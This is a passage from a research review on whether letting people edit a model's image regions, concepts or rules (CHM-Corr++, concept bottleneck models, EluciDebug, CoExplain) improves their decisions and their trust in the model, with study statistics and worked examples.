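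CHM-Corr correctly classifies about 83% of the test photographs in the bird dataset. If people accepted and rejected its predictions on these photographs at the same rates as in the study, team accuracy would be about 81% with fixed explanations and 82% with editing, slightly below what they would get by accepting every prediction.

### What people did when the label changed

Nguyen and colleagues also divided the decisions in the editing group by what happened to the label.

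| Original prediction | After editing | Accepted the original | Rejected the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.80% | 9.20% |
| Right | Became wrong | 75.21% | 24.79% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 47.45% | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Changed, but never to the right species | 37.89% | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Became right | 34.57% | 65.43% |

People seem to have taken it as a sign that the classifier was correct if the label stayed the same when they changed where it looked. This helped when the label was correct, but when it was wrong, they still accepted it almost half the time. When the label changed, they became more suspicious and accepted correct labels about 16 percentage points less often and wrong labels 10 to 13 points less often. In one case, a user's selection changed the correct label, Rufous Hummingbird, to Anna Hummingbird, which gave the user a reason to reject a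 correct prediction.

Even when editing brought up the right species, people accepted the original wrong label about a third of the time. They saw both names and training photographs of each bird, but had to work out which name was correct. Their rejection rate was only 3 percentage points higher than when editing changed the label to another wrong species. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that editing helps most when it produces the right label, but with 397 wrong predictions split among three groups, a gap that small could be chance.

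The table doesn't prove that the changes caused the rejections. A photograph that produces several labels may show a bird that is hard for people to identify too. People who already doubted a label may also have tried more patches, giving it more chances to change. Researchers could test this by letting everyone select patches but showing the new predictions to only a randomly chosen half.

Seeing a system change its answer may have a similar effect outside image classification. In a small think-aloud study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that seeing ChatGPT change its answers was one reason people became less confident. But participants changed their own answers in only 3 of 47 instances, so people can lose confidence without changing their decisions.

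### How much does a stable label tell you?

The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how useful stability was as a clue. People accepted 86.79% of correct predictions overall, which fits the two rates in the table only if about three-quarters of correct predictions kept their label. By the same calculation, between 28% and 47% of wrong predictions kept theirs, depending on how many of the others changed to the correct species.

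A label that stayed the same after editing was therefore more likely to be right than one that changed. But someone who accepted every unchanged label and rejected every changed one would have been correct only 64% to 73% of the time, which is at best about as accurate as the people who saw only fixed explanations. Whether a label changed was too weak a clue to improve much on what people could already see.

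A change in the label would be an even worse reason to reject it in ordinary use, where errors are less common. If labels changed at the same rates and the classifier were right 83% of the time, a stable label would be right 89% to 93% of the time. A label that changed would still be right 64% to 71% of the time, so rejecting every changed label would discard more correct labels than incorrect ones.

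### Why a wrong label can survive every edit

Selecting patches only reorders the same 50 candidate photographs. If none shows the right species, no selection can produce the right label. If only two show it, the species can get at most two of the 20 votes, and it loses whenever another species gets three. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a Chipping Sparrow that CHM-Corr first labelled a Baird Sparrow. As the user tried different patches, the label changed to Clay-colored Sparrow, Vesper Sparrow and Savannah Sparrow, but never to Chipping Sparrow.

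A repeated label is not independent confirmation, because each new prediction uses the same photograph, candidates and similarity measure. A mistake in any of these can affect every prediction.

An answer that stays the same after an image is edited can even be a bad sign, if the edit removed the evidence for it. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial models that answer written questions about images. They erased the lesions from 219 medical images by filling in the area, then asked the models whether the finding was present. Depending on the model, the answer was still yes for 41.1% to 61.6% of the images. The researchers also made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image, leaving the lesion intact, to check that the models were not just reacting to signs of editing.

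Some erasures may have left traces of disease, but the models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time on 20 erasures that specialists had accepted. A doctor who saw the same answer before and after such an edit should trust that answer less, because it evidently didn't depend on the visible lesion.

The meaning of an unchanged label depends on what the user has changed. If a birdwatcher leaves out patches of sky and the label stays the same, that is mildly reassuring, but if it also stays the same when they select only sky, the classifier may be relying on the background. The results for CHM-Corr++ combine all the selections people made, so they can't show whether people interpreted these two cases differently.

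### Could the experiment have missed a benefit?

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Its statistical test appears to treat the 70 batches as if each came from a different person. Even on that assumption, a 95% confidence interval for the effect of editing on the share of wrong predictions rejected runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 7. The real uncertainty is greater because 18 people made all the decisions, so one unusually careful person could have influenced several batches. The groups were unequal in size, but having 35 batches in each would have narrowed the interval only slightly.

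Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of improvement. One is that most of the birds were well centred and clearly visible, so the classifier was already using suitable patches and people could add little. They expect editing to help more in cluttered scenes where the classifier uses the wrong part of the image. The other is that CHM-Corr is itself limited, and in many cases people can't guide it to the right species.

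The 2022 paper supports the idea that people had little room to improve the choice of patches. It tested a version of CHM-Corr that had to use five body parts that bird experts consider important, such as the beak and tail. Accuracy fell from 83.27% to about 81.5%, and stayed below 83% with 10 or 15 parts. The patches that help a person identify a bird may not be the ones that help this classifier.

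Another limitation is that Nguyen and colleagues recruited people who knew about explanation methods, because the interface was complex. Birdwatchers might select more revealing patches and would be better able to judge the new label. They might also recognise more of the birds without help, in which case editing would help them less.

### Other studies of choosing image regions

Later studies do not settle whether editing helps people catch errors. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) had 24 people try out explanations of bird predictions. In some versions, participants could change parts of the bird, such as turning a red wing blue, and see whether the prediction changed. Twenty found this useful for understanding how the model worked in general, but 12 found it overwhelming. Six parts with two options each gave 64 possible images. In 61 of 72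 trials, people tested one change at a time, undoing each before trying the next.

Ratings of how well people understood the model did not differ significantly between these editable explanations and fixed ones, and the study did not measure whether people could spot wrong predictions. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that users might keep editing until an explanation matches what they already believe. They suggest allowing only one edit at a time, so users can see what each edit does.

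People can correct the image region a classifier marks well when they can check it by looking. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, showed 713 people blurred photographs with a box that supposedly marked the face a classifier had detected. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Agreement was the share of the original box that the person's final box covered. In the first of two experiments, it averaged 0.80 when the box was right and 0.18 when it was wrong. Half of the wrong boxes partly covered the face, so perfect corrections would have averaged about 0.13 on the wrong boxes. In the second experiment, the averages were 0.84 and 0.31.

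These participants could tell right boxes from wrong ones far better than the machine-learning experts could tell right species from wrong ones. But everyone in the study could move the boxes, so the results can't show whether moving them helped. The task was also easier to check, since finding a blurred face takes no special knowledge. Someone could place a box correctly around a bird's beak without knowing the bird's species.

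*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* (2019) describes an earlier medical tool that searches for images similar to a tissue sample. Twelve pathologists used it with and without features for refining the search, including one for cropping the sample to the region that mattered. They rated the tool's capability 6.0 out of 7 with these features and 4.7 without them, and found the results more useful with them. Their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate (p = 0.55), but each person saw only three images in each version, too few for the study to detect a small improvement.

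The most encouraging result comes from breast screening. In *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013) had 12 readers examine 200 cases with a system that showed its suspicion score for a location only when the reader asked about it. Readers' scores for finding masses with few false alarms rose from 0.57 without help to 0.62 with this system. Automatic marks on the image made no difference. Asking about a location may have helped because it gave readers a separate assessment of something they had noticed, whereas CHM-Corr++ users had to infer one from whether the label changed.

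Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, points out that cancers were much more common in that study than in real screening, and that readers saw some mammograms more than once. In Kunar's experiment, students searched for cancers that appeared in 10% of mammograms, gave an answer, and could then choose whether to see the computer's marks. They chose to see them only 34% of the time. Compared with always showing the marks from the start, making them optional reduced false alarms from 30% to 17% but raised the share of cancers missed from 26% to 32%, and did not improve overall discrimination. The experiment doesn't contradict the result from breast screening, because the students chose whether to get help, not which region to ask about. But it suggests that people may not use an optional tool in many of the cases where it could catch an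 error.

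## Do people decide better when they can change the concepts behind a prediction?

In two large experiments, people who could see a model's concepts classified more accurately than people working alone, but being able to change the concepts brought no detectable further benefit. People can correct a concept without knowing the right label. For example, someone who can't tell two species of sparrow apart may still be able to see whether a bird's chest is striped. If the classifier shows that it missed the stripes, that person can correct it and get a new label. Users of CHM-Corr++ had no such option and could check its new label only if they knew the birds.

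### How a concept edit changes the label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn an ordinary neural network into a classifier of this kind. The model has two parts. An encoder, g, turns the input x into a list of concept values, and a predictor, f, computes the label from those values alone:

y = f(g(x))

An edit replaces one or more concept values with the user's own, and f then computes the label again.

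Here is an invented model that separates Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows. It uses three concepts, each coded +1 if present and −1 if absent:

score = 2.0 × striped chest + 0.5 × white throat − 1.5 × warm eyebrow − 0.3

The probability that the bird is a Savannah sparrow is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)). Suppose the bird has a striped chest, a white throat and no warm-coloured eyebrow, but the encoder misses the stripes. The score is −2.0 + 0.5 + 1.5 − 0.3 = −0.3, which gives a probability of 0.43, so the model predicts Le Conte's. When the user switches "striped chest" on, the score rises to 3.7, the probability rises to 0.98, and the label changes to Savannah.

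A wrong concept doesn't always produce a wrong label. If the encoder had missed only the white throat, the probability would have been 0.94 and the label would have been right without any edit. A mistaken edit can also make a right label wrong. If someone switches off stripes that really are there, the probability falls from 0.98 back to 0.43.

Koh and colleagues measure concept accuracy, how often the model gets the concepts right, separately from task accuracy, how often it gets the final label right. Their most accurate concept bottleneck model for classifying birds into 200 species got about 97% of concept values right but only 80% of labels.

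### When a machine makes the corrections

Much of the evidence that concept edits work comes from simulations in which a computer replaces the model's concept values with the true ones. Koh and colleagues ran such a simulation on a model that uses ten concepts, such as bone spurs, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3. Inserting the true values of just two concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird model also improved substantially, but only after corrections to several groups of concepts.

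These simulations show that f makes good use of correct information, but they leave out the user, who has to notice which concepts are wrong, know the right values, and then decide whether to believe the new label. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because the simulation assumes that experts never misidentify a concept. They also gave every bird of a species the same concept values, so each value the computer inserted was partly a hint about the species. They say it would take more careful human studies to show that a radiologist benefits from working with the model.

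Researchers still use this method. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), correcting wrong concepts raised the AUC for cancer diagnosis by 0.011 to 0.139, depending on the type of abnormality. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The paper acknowledges that its test assumes someone already knows which concepts are wrong. In *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026), inserting 18 true concepts raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points, to 82.8%. A dermatologist might need to check all 18 on every image to get the same gain.

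When *CoPA* (2025) simulated edits to the concepts behind predictions on images of skin lesions, correcting one wrong concept raised accuracy by 0.5 points, while making one right concept wrong lowered it by 2.4 points. If these are the average effects of one edit, about 83% of a user's edits would have to be right to keep accuracy from falling.

Real people's answers are less reliable than the inserted values. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 online participants to describe 28 features, such as wing colour, in each of two bird photographs. Participants who were unsure could spread their answer over several options. When the researchers fed the answers into a model as edits, some edits corrected wrong labels and others made correct labels wrong. Some did harm even when a program given the correct species chose which features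 to replace. However, the test was harder than using an editing interface, because participants had to describe even the parts of the bird they couldn't see, which users of an interface could leave unchanged.

Even a correct edit can fail if a concept value doesn't mean what its name suggests. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes how concept values can leak other information about the label, especially when the encoder and predictor are trained together. For example, a model might give "striped chest" a slightly higher value for one striped species than for another. Replacing both values with a plain "yes" would remove a difference the predictor relies on. Koh and colleagues similarly found that inserting true concepts slightly increased the error of an X-ray model trained to prioritize the grade far above the concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck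 Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model with enough concepts can predict labels accurately even if its concept values don't match their names, so high task accuracy doesn't guarantee that edits will have sensible effects.

### Clinicians and card players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, let people edit a model's concepts themselves. In their first study, 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology each judged whether ten images showed a melanoma or a harmless growth called a seborrhoeic keratosis. The model was right on seven of the ten. All the clinicians could change its concepts with sliders, and seven did, making 93 edits on 32 of the 120 images the whole group judged.

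In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with a model that recommended moves. Its concepts, such as the total of the player's hand, described the cards on the table. Some players saw only the recommendation, some also saw the concepts, and 52 could both see and edit the concepts. Of these, 23 made edits.

Each player used one of two models. The better one had 98.9% task accuracy and 99.8% concept accuracy, and the weaker one had 81.3% and 96.4%. In discussing their results, Furby and colleagues mistakenly give the concept accuracies as task accuracies, which makes players look far too wary of the weaker model. Players agreed with it 75% of the time, which is about 22 points below its concept accuracy but only about 7 points below its task accuracy.

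Furby and colleagues treated agreement with the model as a sign of trust. They report that editing the concepts lowered agreement among the clinicians but raised it among the card players. This comparison depends on which of the model's labels is used to measure agreement.

| Agreement with | Clinicians, no edit | Clinicians, edit | Players, no edit | Players, edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's first label | 81.8% | 65.6% | 77.1% | 76.7% |
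| Its last label | – | 65.6% | – | 83.3% |
| Any label it gave | 81.8% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 86.7% |

Editing the concepts made almost no difference to the players' results when only a match with the first label counted. The rise to 86.7% is on a measure that counts a match with any of the model's labels, and some of it may come from players who adjusted the concepts until the model recommended the move they already wanted.

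Clinicians' agreement with the model fell from 81.8% to 65.6%, and Furby and colleagues concluded that editing helped calibrate trust because 65.6% is closer to the model's accuracy of 70%. This conclusion is weak. The 65.6% is 21 of only 32 images, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 82%. The 70% is also the model's accuracy on all ten images, but the clinicians chose which images to edit. If they mainly chose images where the model looked wrong, the model may have been right on far fewer than 70% of them, and agreeing with it 65.6% of the time would be too often.

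Even if both percentages applied to the same images, we could infer little from them about case-by-case calibration. The clinicians' accuracy is more informative, and it was nearly the same for those who edited (78.6%) and those who did not (78.0%).

Furby and colleagues found that Blackjack players who edited the concepts were not significantly more accurate either, compared with players who could edit but didn't (p = 0.195) or players who never had the option (p = 0.27). But players who saw the concepts without being able to edit them did better than players who saw only the recommendation (p = 0.042, in a one-sided test for improvement). With about 13 people in each of eight groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from editing.

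Part of the explanation is that the edits often made the concept values more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's labels, except with the weaker Blackjack model. Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 edits changed the label. Many edits were probably experiments, since players returned about a quarter of the values they changed to near the original. Furby and colleagues also suspect that people and models gave different weights to the same concepts. For example, a clinician may correct the feature that matters most to a dermatologist when the model barely uses it.

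### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two much larger experiments, with final samples of 363 and 342 people. In the first, participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, participants saw three example photographs each of Savannah sparrows and Le Conte's sparrows, then had to tell the two species apart.

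Each participant judged ten items without learning whether their answers were right. One group worked alone, another saw the model's label, and a third saw the label and six concepts. A fourth saw the same information as the third and could also switch each concept on or off and see the label update. The email concepts included time pressure and a request for a reply, and the bird concepts included a striped chest and a white throat. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of each person's ten.

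| Support | Emails, all | Sparrows, all | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The approximate figures follow from the other columns, and rounding could put them off by up to 5 points.

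With emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than alone, and the three did not differ reliably overall. With sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did reliably better than the unaided group, but they did not do reliably better than the group that saw only the label.

Comparing fixed with editable concepts isolates the effect of editing. There was no difference for emails and a difference of about one point for sparrows, but the sparrow result is too imprecise to rule out a loss or gain of up to about 6 points.

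When the model misidentified a sparrow, people who could edit the concepts still gave the model's answer 40% of the time. About 31% of unaided people made the same mistakes without seeing the label, so the model did not cause all of these errors. Discrimination was somewhat better with editable concepts (d′ of roughly 1.5) than with fixed concepts (1.3) or the label alone (1.2). But none of the differences between groups on the model's errors was statistically reliable.

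With emails, concepts helped people resist the model's errors, most clearly when people couldn't edit them. When the model was wrong, people were right 55% of the time if they saw only the label and 68% of the time if they also saw fixed concepts (p = 0.047). People who could edit the concepts scored between these two groups.

### Many wrong concepts stayed wrong

People changed wrong concepts more often than right ones. They changed 22% of the wrong email concepts and 9% of the right ones, and 33% of the wrong sparrow concepts and 5% of the right ones. But they left most of the wrong concepts unchanged in both tasks, although the instructions asked them to correct the concepts even when they agreed with the label.

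About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows). Those who did edit changed about half of the wrong sparrow concepts and about a third of the wrong email concepts.

Correcting concepts could also improve accuracy far more for sparrows than for emails. Bogani and colleagues tested how well each model predicted labels when it received the annotated concept values instead of its own. The sparrow model's accuracy on the 59 test photographs rose from 81.4% to 100%, so someone who set all six concepts as the annotators did would always have got the right label. The score was perfect partly because the annotations are the same for every bird of a species. The email model's accuracy rose only from 92.3% to about 93%, so even perfect corrections would have made little difference.

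Concept accuracy and task accuracy can also differ widely. The sparrow model got only about 60% of the annotated concepts right on its test photographs, yet it named the right species 81% of the time. The weaker Blackjack model reached the same task accuracy with 96% of its concepts right.

The email concepts were also harder for people to judge. When two of the researchers independently marked the concepts in the study's items, they agreed on 90% for sparrows but only 74% for emails. Bogani and colleagues conclude that editable concepts help most when the task is unfamiliar and the concepts are easy to see. Their results fit this conclusion, but the two tasks differed in both respects and also in how much a correct edit could achieve. We therefore can't tell from these experiments which difference mattered.

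The interface also limited what users could correct. Each concept's box was either on or off, but the model also used the strength of each detection. If it detected the stripes only weakly, the box looked right, and the user could not confirm that the stripes were clearly there. The label could therefore be wrong even when all six boxes were right.

### Did editing help the people who used it?

In the sparrow task, people classified 88% of photographs correctly when they had made at least one edit and 79% when they had made none. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Because people chose which cases to edit, this comparison doesn't show that the edits caused the difference.

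Bogani and colleagues also compared the groups after removing everyone who never edited. The remaining sparrow participants averaged 86% accuracy, compared with 79% for people who saw only the label, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). They attribute the improvement mainly to people resisting the model's errors better, since removing the non-editors raised accuracy from 60% to 65% where the model was wrong and only from 89% to 91% where it was right. But the model was right on four times as many photographs as it was wrong on, so the 2-point rise adds 1.6 points to overall accuracy and the 5-point rise adds only 1. The editors' advantage over the label-only group was also statistically significant only where the model was right.

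People who edited may also have done better in this comparison because they were more careful to begin with. The label-only group presumably included similar numbers of less engaged people, but the researchers had no way to identify and remove them. If 35% of that group would never have edited, and they averaged 75%, the other 65% must have averaged about 81%, and the advantage of people who edited would shrink from 7 points to 5.

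Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains the whole result, because removing non-editors from the email study did not bring an improvement comparable to the one in the sparrow study. Their supplementary tables only weakly support this reply. In the email study, removing non-editors raised the odds of a correct answer from 1.65 to 2.04 times the odds when working alone, an increase of about 24%. In the sparrow study, it raised them from 1.98 to 2.69 times, an increase of about 36%. The increase in the email study is smaller but still substantial for a task in which editing an email had no clear link with judging it correctly. We would expect this if the people who edited were simply more careful.

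The random assignment allows a fairer estimate. People who could edit but never did saw the same screen as people with fixed concepts, so the option to edit probably had little effect on them. If so, the one-point difference between the two sparrow groups came entirely from the 65% who edited, and editing raised their accuracy by about 1.5 points. This estimate is very uncertain, but it is much smaller than the 7-point gap between people who edited and people who saw only the label. Much of that gap could come from seeing the concepts and from differences between people who chose to edit and those who didn't.

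In the sparrow study, another kind of selection may have made editing look less useful than it was. The researchers excluded 196 people who failed an attention check. Of these, 130 had worked alone, 38 had seen only the label, and 9 could edit. The people who remained in the first two groups may therefore have been unusually attentive. As with CHM-Corr++, a better test would let everyone edit but show the new label to only a random half.

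### Confidence and trust

The option to edit did not change people's confidence in their answers about emails. With sparrows, median confidence was 4 out of 6 for people who could edit and 3 for people who worked alone. But people who could edit were not reliably more confident than people who saw only the label.

Bogani and colleagues measured overall trust in the model with eight statements and found no reliable difference between the groups in either experiment. After they excluded people who never edited, the groups differed on one statement, "The system can perform the task better than a novice human user". People who had edited agreed with it less than people who had seen only the label, with medians of 3.5 and 4 out of 7 for emails, and 4 and 5 for sparrows. This evidence is weak because it rests on one statement out of eight and on the same selected group of people, but it is consistent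 with the loss of trust that Honeycutt and colleagues found when people corrected a face detector.

The lower ratings were also less accurate. The model was right on 80% of these items, while unaided participants were right on 76% of the emails and 73% of the sparrows. The participants were novices, at least with the sparrows. Editing may have shown them how often the model misread a chest or a throat, but they could not see how often it still identified the right species.

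An exploratory analysis of the sparrow data suggests that editing might partly correct this impression. Bogani and colleagues looked only at photographs that the model had labelled correctly and counted the wrong concepts on each. Each additional wrong concept seemed to make people with fixed concepts less likely to accept the right label, but not people who could edit the concepts. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.042), although neither group's trend was reliable by itself. Someone who corrects a missed white throat and sees the label stay the same learns that the mistake didn't matter. Without a way to check this, people may reject a correct prediction.

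## What happens when people edit the features or rules a model uses?

Unlike a change to one photograph's concepts, an edit to a rule or feature also affects later predictions, so one mistaken edit can cause many errors. Suppose a classifier's rule that red birds are Summer Tanagers is right for 80 photographs and wrong for 20 that show Cardinals. A user who sees only three of these photographs, all of Cardinals, and changes the rule to "red birds are Cardinals" will correct 20 labels but make the other 80 wrong. The edit will seem to have worked because all three photographs the user saw will now have the right label.

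### Edits that helped only on the data people saw

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, asked 25 machine-learning practitioners to improve a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Each practitioner decided, for each of 56 words, whether the model should use it. After each decision the model retrained, and the practitioners could see how its performance had changed on a set of reviews.

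On those reviews, the average F1 score rose from 0.767 to 0.807. On held-out reviews, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763, a change that could be due to chance. Practitioners who trusted the on-screen score would have thought they had improved the model, when on average they had not. Wu and colleagues also simulated edits with other datasets and learning algorithms and again found no reliable average benefit. However, *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019) links interactive work on understandable rules to better performance on new data.

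### Explanatory debugging

In explanatory debugging, a system explains its predictions and the user corrects it by changing the explanation. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* with EluciDebug, a program that sorted messages into hockey and baseball. Users could add or remove the words the program relied on, and drag a bar to change how much a word counted.

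The program estimated how probable each word was in messages about each topic:

probability of a word = (p + F) ÷ (sum of p + F over all words)

F is the number of times a word appears in a topic's training messages, and p is an imaginary extra count, normally 1, which the user changes by dragging the bar. Suppose "Stanley" appears three times in the hockey messages and never in the baseball ones, and p + F adds up to 100 across all the words in each topic. "Stanley" is then four times as probable in hockey as in baseball (4% against 1%). If the user raises its p for hockey from 1 to 5, the probabilities become 8 ÷ 104 and 1 ÷ 100, so the word is about 7.7 times as probable in hockey. This nearly doubles the odds of "hockey" for any message that mentions Stanley once.

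In the experiment, 40 people used EluciDebug and 37 used a version without explanations, which they could correct only by labelling messages. Both versions started with ten labelled messages. After 30 minutes, the average F1 was 0.85 for classifiers whose users could edit words and 0.77 for the others. But when the researchers rebuilt the classifiers to use every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group's classifiers scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. That group had labelled an average of 182 messages each, compared with 47 for the people editing words.

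The people who edited words also scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked (15.8 points out of 24, against 10.4). Most of the difference came from words with no obvious link to a topic. This group had a chart of the important words during the test and the other group did not, which makes the result less impressive. The people who edited had also seen explanations throughout, so the experiment can't separate the effect of editing from the effect of reading explanations. Kulesza and colleagues asked participants how helpful the program was and how hard they had worked, but not how much they trusted it.

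### Explanations and feedback, tested separately

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, varied explanations and feedback independently, again with emails about hockey and baseball. They ran two experiments with 180 people each, one using a classifier that was 76.5% accurate on test emails and the other using one that was 94.4% accurate. Everyone reviewed 20 labelled emails. Half saw the three words that had most influenced each label. A third could give no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the labels, and a third named three words the model should use. The researchers said the model would learn from the feedback after the 20 emails, but they did not apply it until the study was over.

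The table gives the share of people who agreed, at least slightly, that they would be frustrated using the model and that they would trust it. Each row covers about 30 people per model.

| Explanation | Feedback | Frustrated, 76% model | Frustrated, 94% model | Trusting, 76% model | Trusting, 94% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Words | 48% | 10% | 45% | 83% |
| Yes | Labels | 62% | 27% | 38% | 77% |
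| Yes | None | 73% | 23% | 30% | 73% |
| No | Words | 23% | 20% | 77% | 63% |
| No | Labels | 27% | 20% | 73% | 70% |
| No | None | 50% | 7% | 57% | 90% |

With the weaker model, explanations increased frustration and reduced trust, probably because people could see that the model relied on poor words. Being able to give feedback reduced frustration and increased trust. With the better model, neither explanations nor feedback reliably changed frustration, but people who had to suggest words without seeing an explanation trusted the model less than people who saw no explanation and gave no feedback.

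Comparing trust in the two models gives a rough idea of overall calibration. The share of people who trusted the model was about 40 percentage points higher for the better model among those who saw explanations, but no higher among those who gave feedback without explanations. Smith-Renner and colleagues did not test this comparison, and it is between small groups in separate experiments. Still, it suggests that asking for feedback can keep people from noticing a model's weakness when they don't see explanations.

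These people may have been rating the model they expected to get after their feedback. When the researchers later applied each person's feedback to the weaker model, its average accuracy rose to 86.2% with suggested words and 83.6% with labels, so some extra trust was reasonable. Suggesting words raised people's trust in the weaker model even though it lowered their opinion of its current accuracy. In Honeycutt and colleagues' face-detection study, by contrast, correcting outputs lowered trust.

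Some people expected the model to improve when they had no reason to. Of the 60 who gave the weaker model no feedback, 53% thought it would now correctly label an email it had previously mislabeled.

### How CoExplain turns rules into a model and back

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) went further in *Editable XAI* by letting people rewrite all of a model's rules. Their system, CoExplain, works with tables of facts, such as a person's age, education and working hours, and has three modes.

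In the reading mode, the system explains a neural network by training a decision tree to imitate its answers. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone is married and then whether they work more than 36 hours a week. In the user study, the trees gave the same answer as the network about 97% of the time.

In the writing mode, the user draws a tree and the system converts it into an equivalent neural network. Each question becomes a pair of neurons, one for yes and one for no. Where a path requires two answers, p and q, another neuron computes max(0, p + q − 1), which is 1 only if both are 1. Where several paths lead to the same label, the output neuron adds their values and caps the total at 1, so any one path is enough to produce that label.

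The third mode improves the user's rules automatically. Since the rules are now a network, the system can train it on labelled data, either moving only the thresholds (36 hours might become 38) or rearranging the whole tree. Training minimises

error on the data + λ₁ × difference from the user's predictions + λ₂ × difference from the user's tree

The difference between trees is the number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one into the other. The user sets λ₁ and λ₂ with two sliders, and higher values keep the result closer to the original rules. The system then shows the new tree beside the old one, and the user can accept all, part or none of it.

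### People preferred their own rules

Before designing the automatic improvements, Chen and colleagues watched 14 university students write rules to predict income, house prices and heart disease. The students received a guideline tree for each task and could see how accurate their own rules were. The guideline trees were more accurate, but most students preferred rules that followed their own reasoning. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic".

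This may be sensible when a person knows something the data don't show. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (2022) describes user-written rules as a patch that takes effect at once when, for example, a policy has changed since the training data were collected. But only one of the 14 students was studying medicine, and many didn't know where to set thresholds, including one who asked what a normal resting blood pressure was.

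### What the CoExplain experiment found

The main experiment had 43 participants. Fifteen could only read the model's tree, 14 could edit it by hand, and 14 could edit it with automatic improvements. All worked on the same three tasks, with 20 cases in each.

Chen and colleagues deliberately created disagreement between people and the model. They split each dataset in two, by sex for income and heart disease and by building age for house prices, then trained the model on one part and derived the guideline tree from the other. For each case, participants predicted the model's answer, first without seeing its rules and then with the rules on screen.

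| Average | Read-only | Editable | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer predicted correctly, rules hidden | 63% | 84% | 82% |
| Model's answer predicted correctly, rules visible | 71% | 90% | 91% |
| Model's accuracy on its original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Model's accuracy on the guideline's kind of data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Changes needed to match the guideline tree | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
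| Edits made | – | 14.1 | 9.0 |
| Rounds of editing | – | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Minutes spent editing | – | 7.2 | 3.4 |

Automatic improvement saved work and recovered about half of the accuracy that hand editing had lost on the original kind of data. On the guideline's kind of data, both editing groups had more accurate models on average, although the overall difference between the three groups was not statistically significant. Whether the edits were good therefore depends on which kind of case the model will be used on. The people who edited had also started from the guideline tree, and anyone who copied it would have matched it perfectly.

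The 14 students in the earlier study seem to have been the editable group here too, since both groups have the labels E1 to E14 and the paper analyses the students' predictions with the main results. If so, the researchers can't have assigned everyone to the three groups at random at the same time, which weakens comparisons with the editable group.

### Did people understand the model, or did it come to resemble them?

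Chen and colleagues treat correct predictions of the model's answers as a sign of understanding, but readers predicted a model trained on unfamiliar data, while editors predicted one that followed rules they had written or approved. Editors would often have predicted their model's answers correctly just by giving their own opinions.

Readers also did surprisingly badly even though they could see the rules. They averaged 71%, while following the tree exactly would have scored about 97%. Some may have misread the tree, and others may have answered with what they believed instead of what the tree implied. A fairer comparison would give each reader a tree that an editor had written. If editors still predicted the tree's answers better, writing the rules would have helped them understand it, beyond any benefit from the rules being simpler.

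Even real understanding of this kind is not the same as calibrated trust, because someone can predict every answer a model gives without knowing which answers are wrong. The experiment didn't have participants accept or reject predictions, and its questionnaire covered understanding, ease of use and agreement with the suggested improvements, but not trust. In interviews, one participant connected agreement with trust: "AI's prediction and my prediction are in line. I can trust AI's prediction."

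Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who know little about a model's performance decide how far to rely on it by whether it agrees with their own confident judgments. Such agreement is a reasonable clue when the model reached its answers independently, but much less so when the user has edited the model to agree.

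### Losing a second opinion

A model that copies its user's reasoning will also copy the user's errors. Suppose there are two possible labels, a person working alone gets 70 of 100 cases right, and a model gets 80 right. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong on 6 cases. Now suppose the person edits the model. It still gets 80 right, but more of its errors are on cases the person also gets wrong.

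| | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 68 |
| Only the model right | 24 | 12 |
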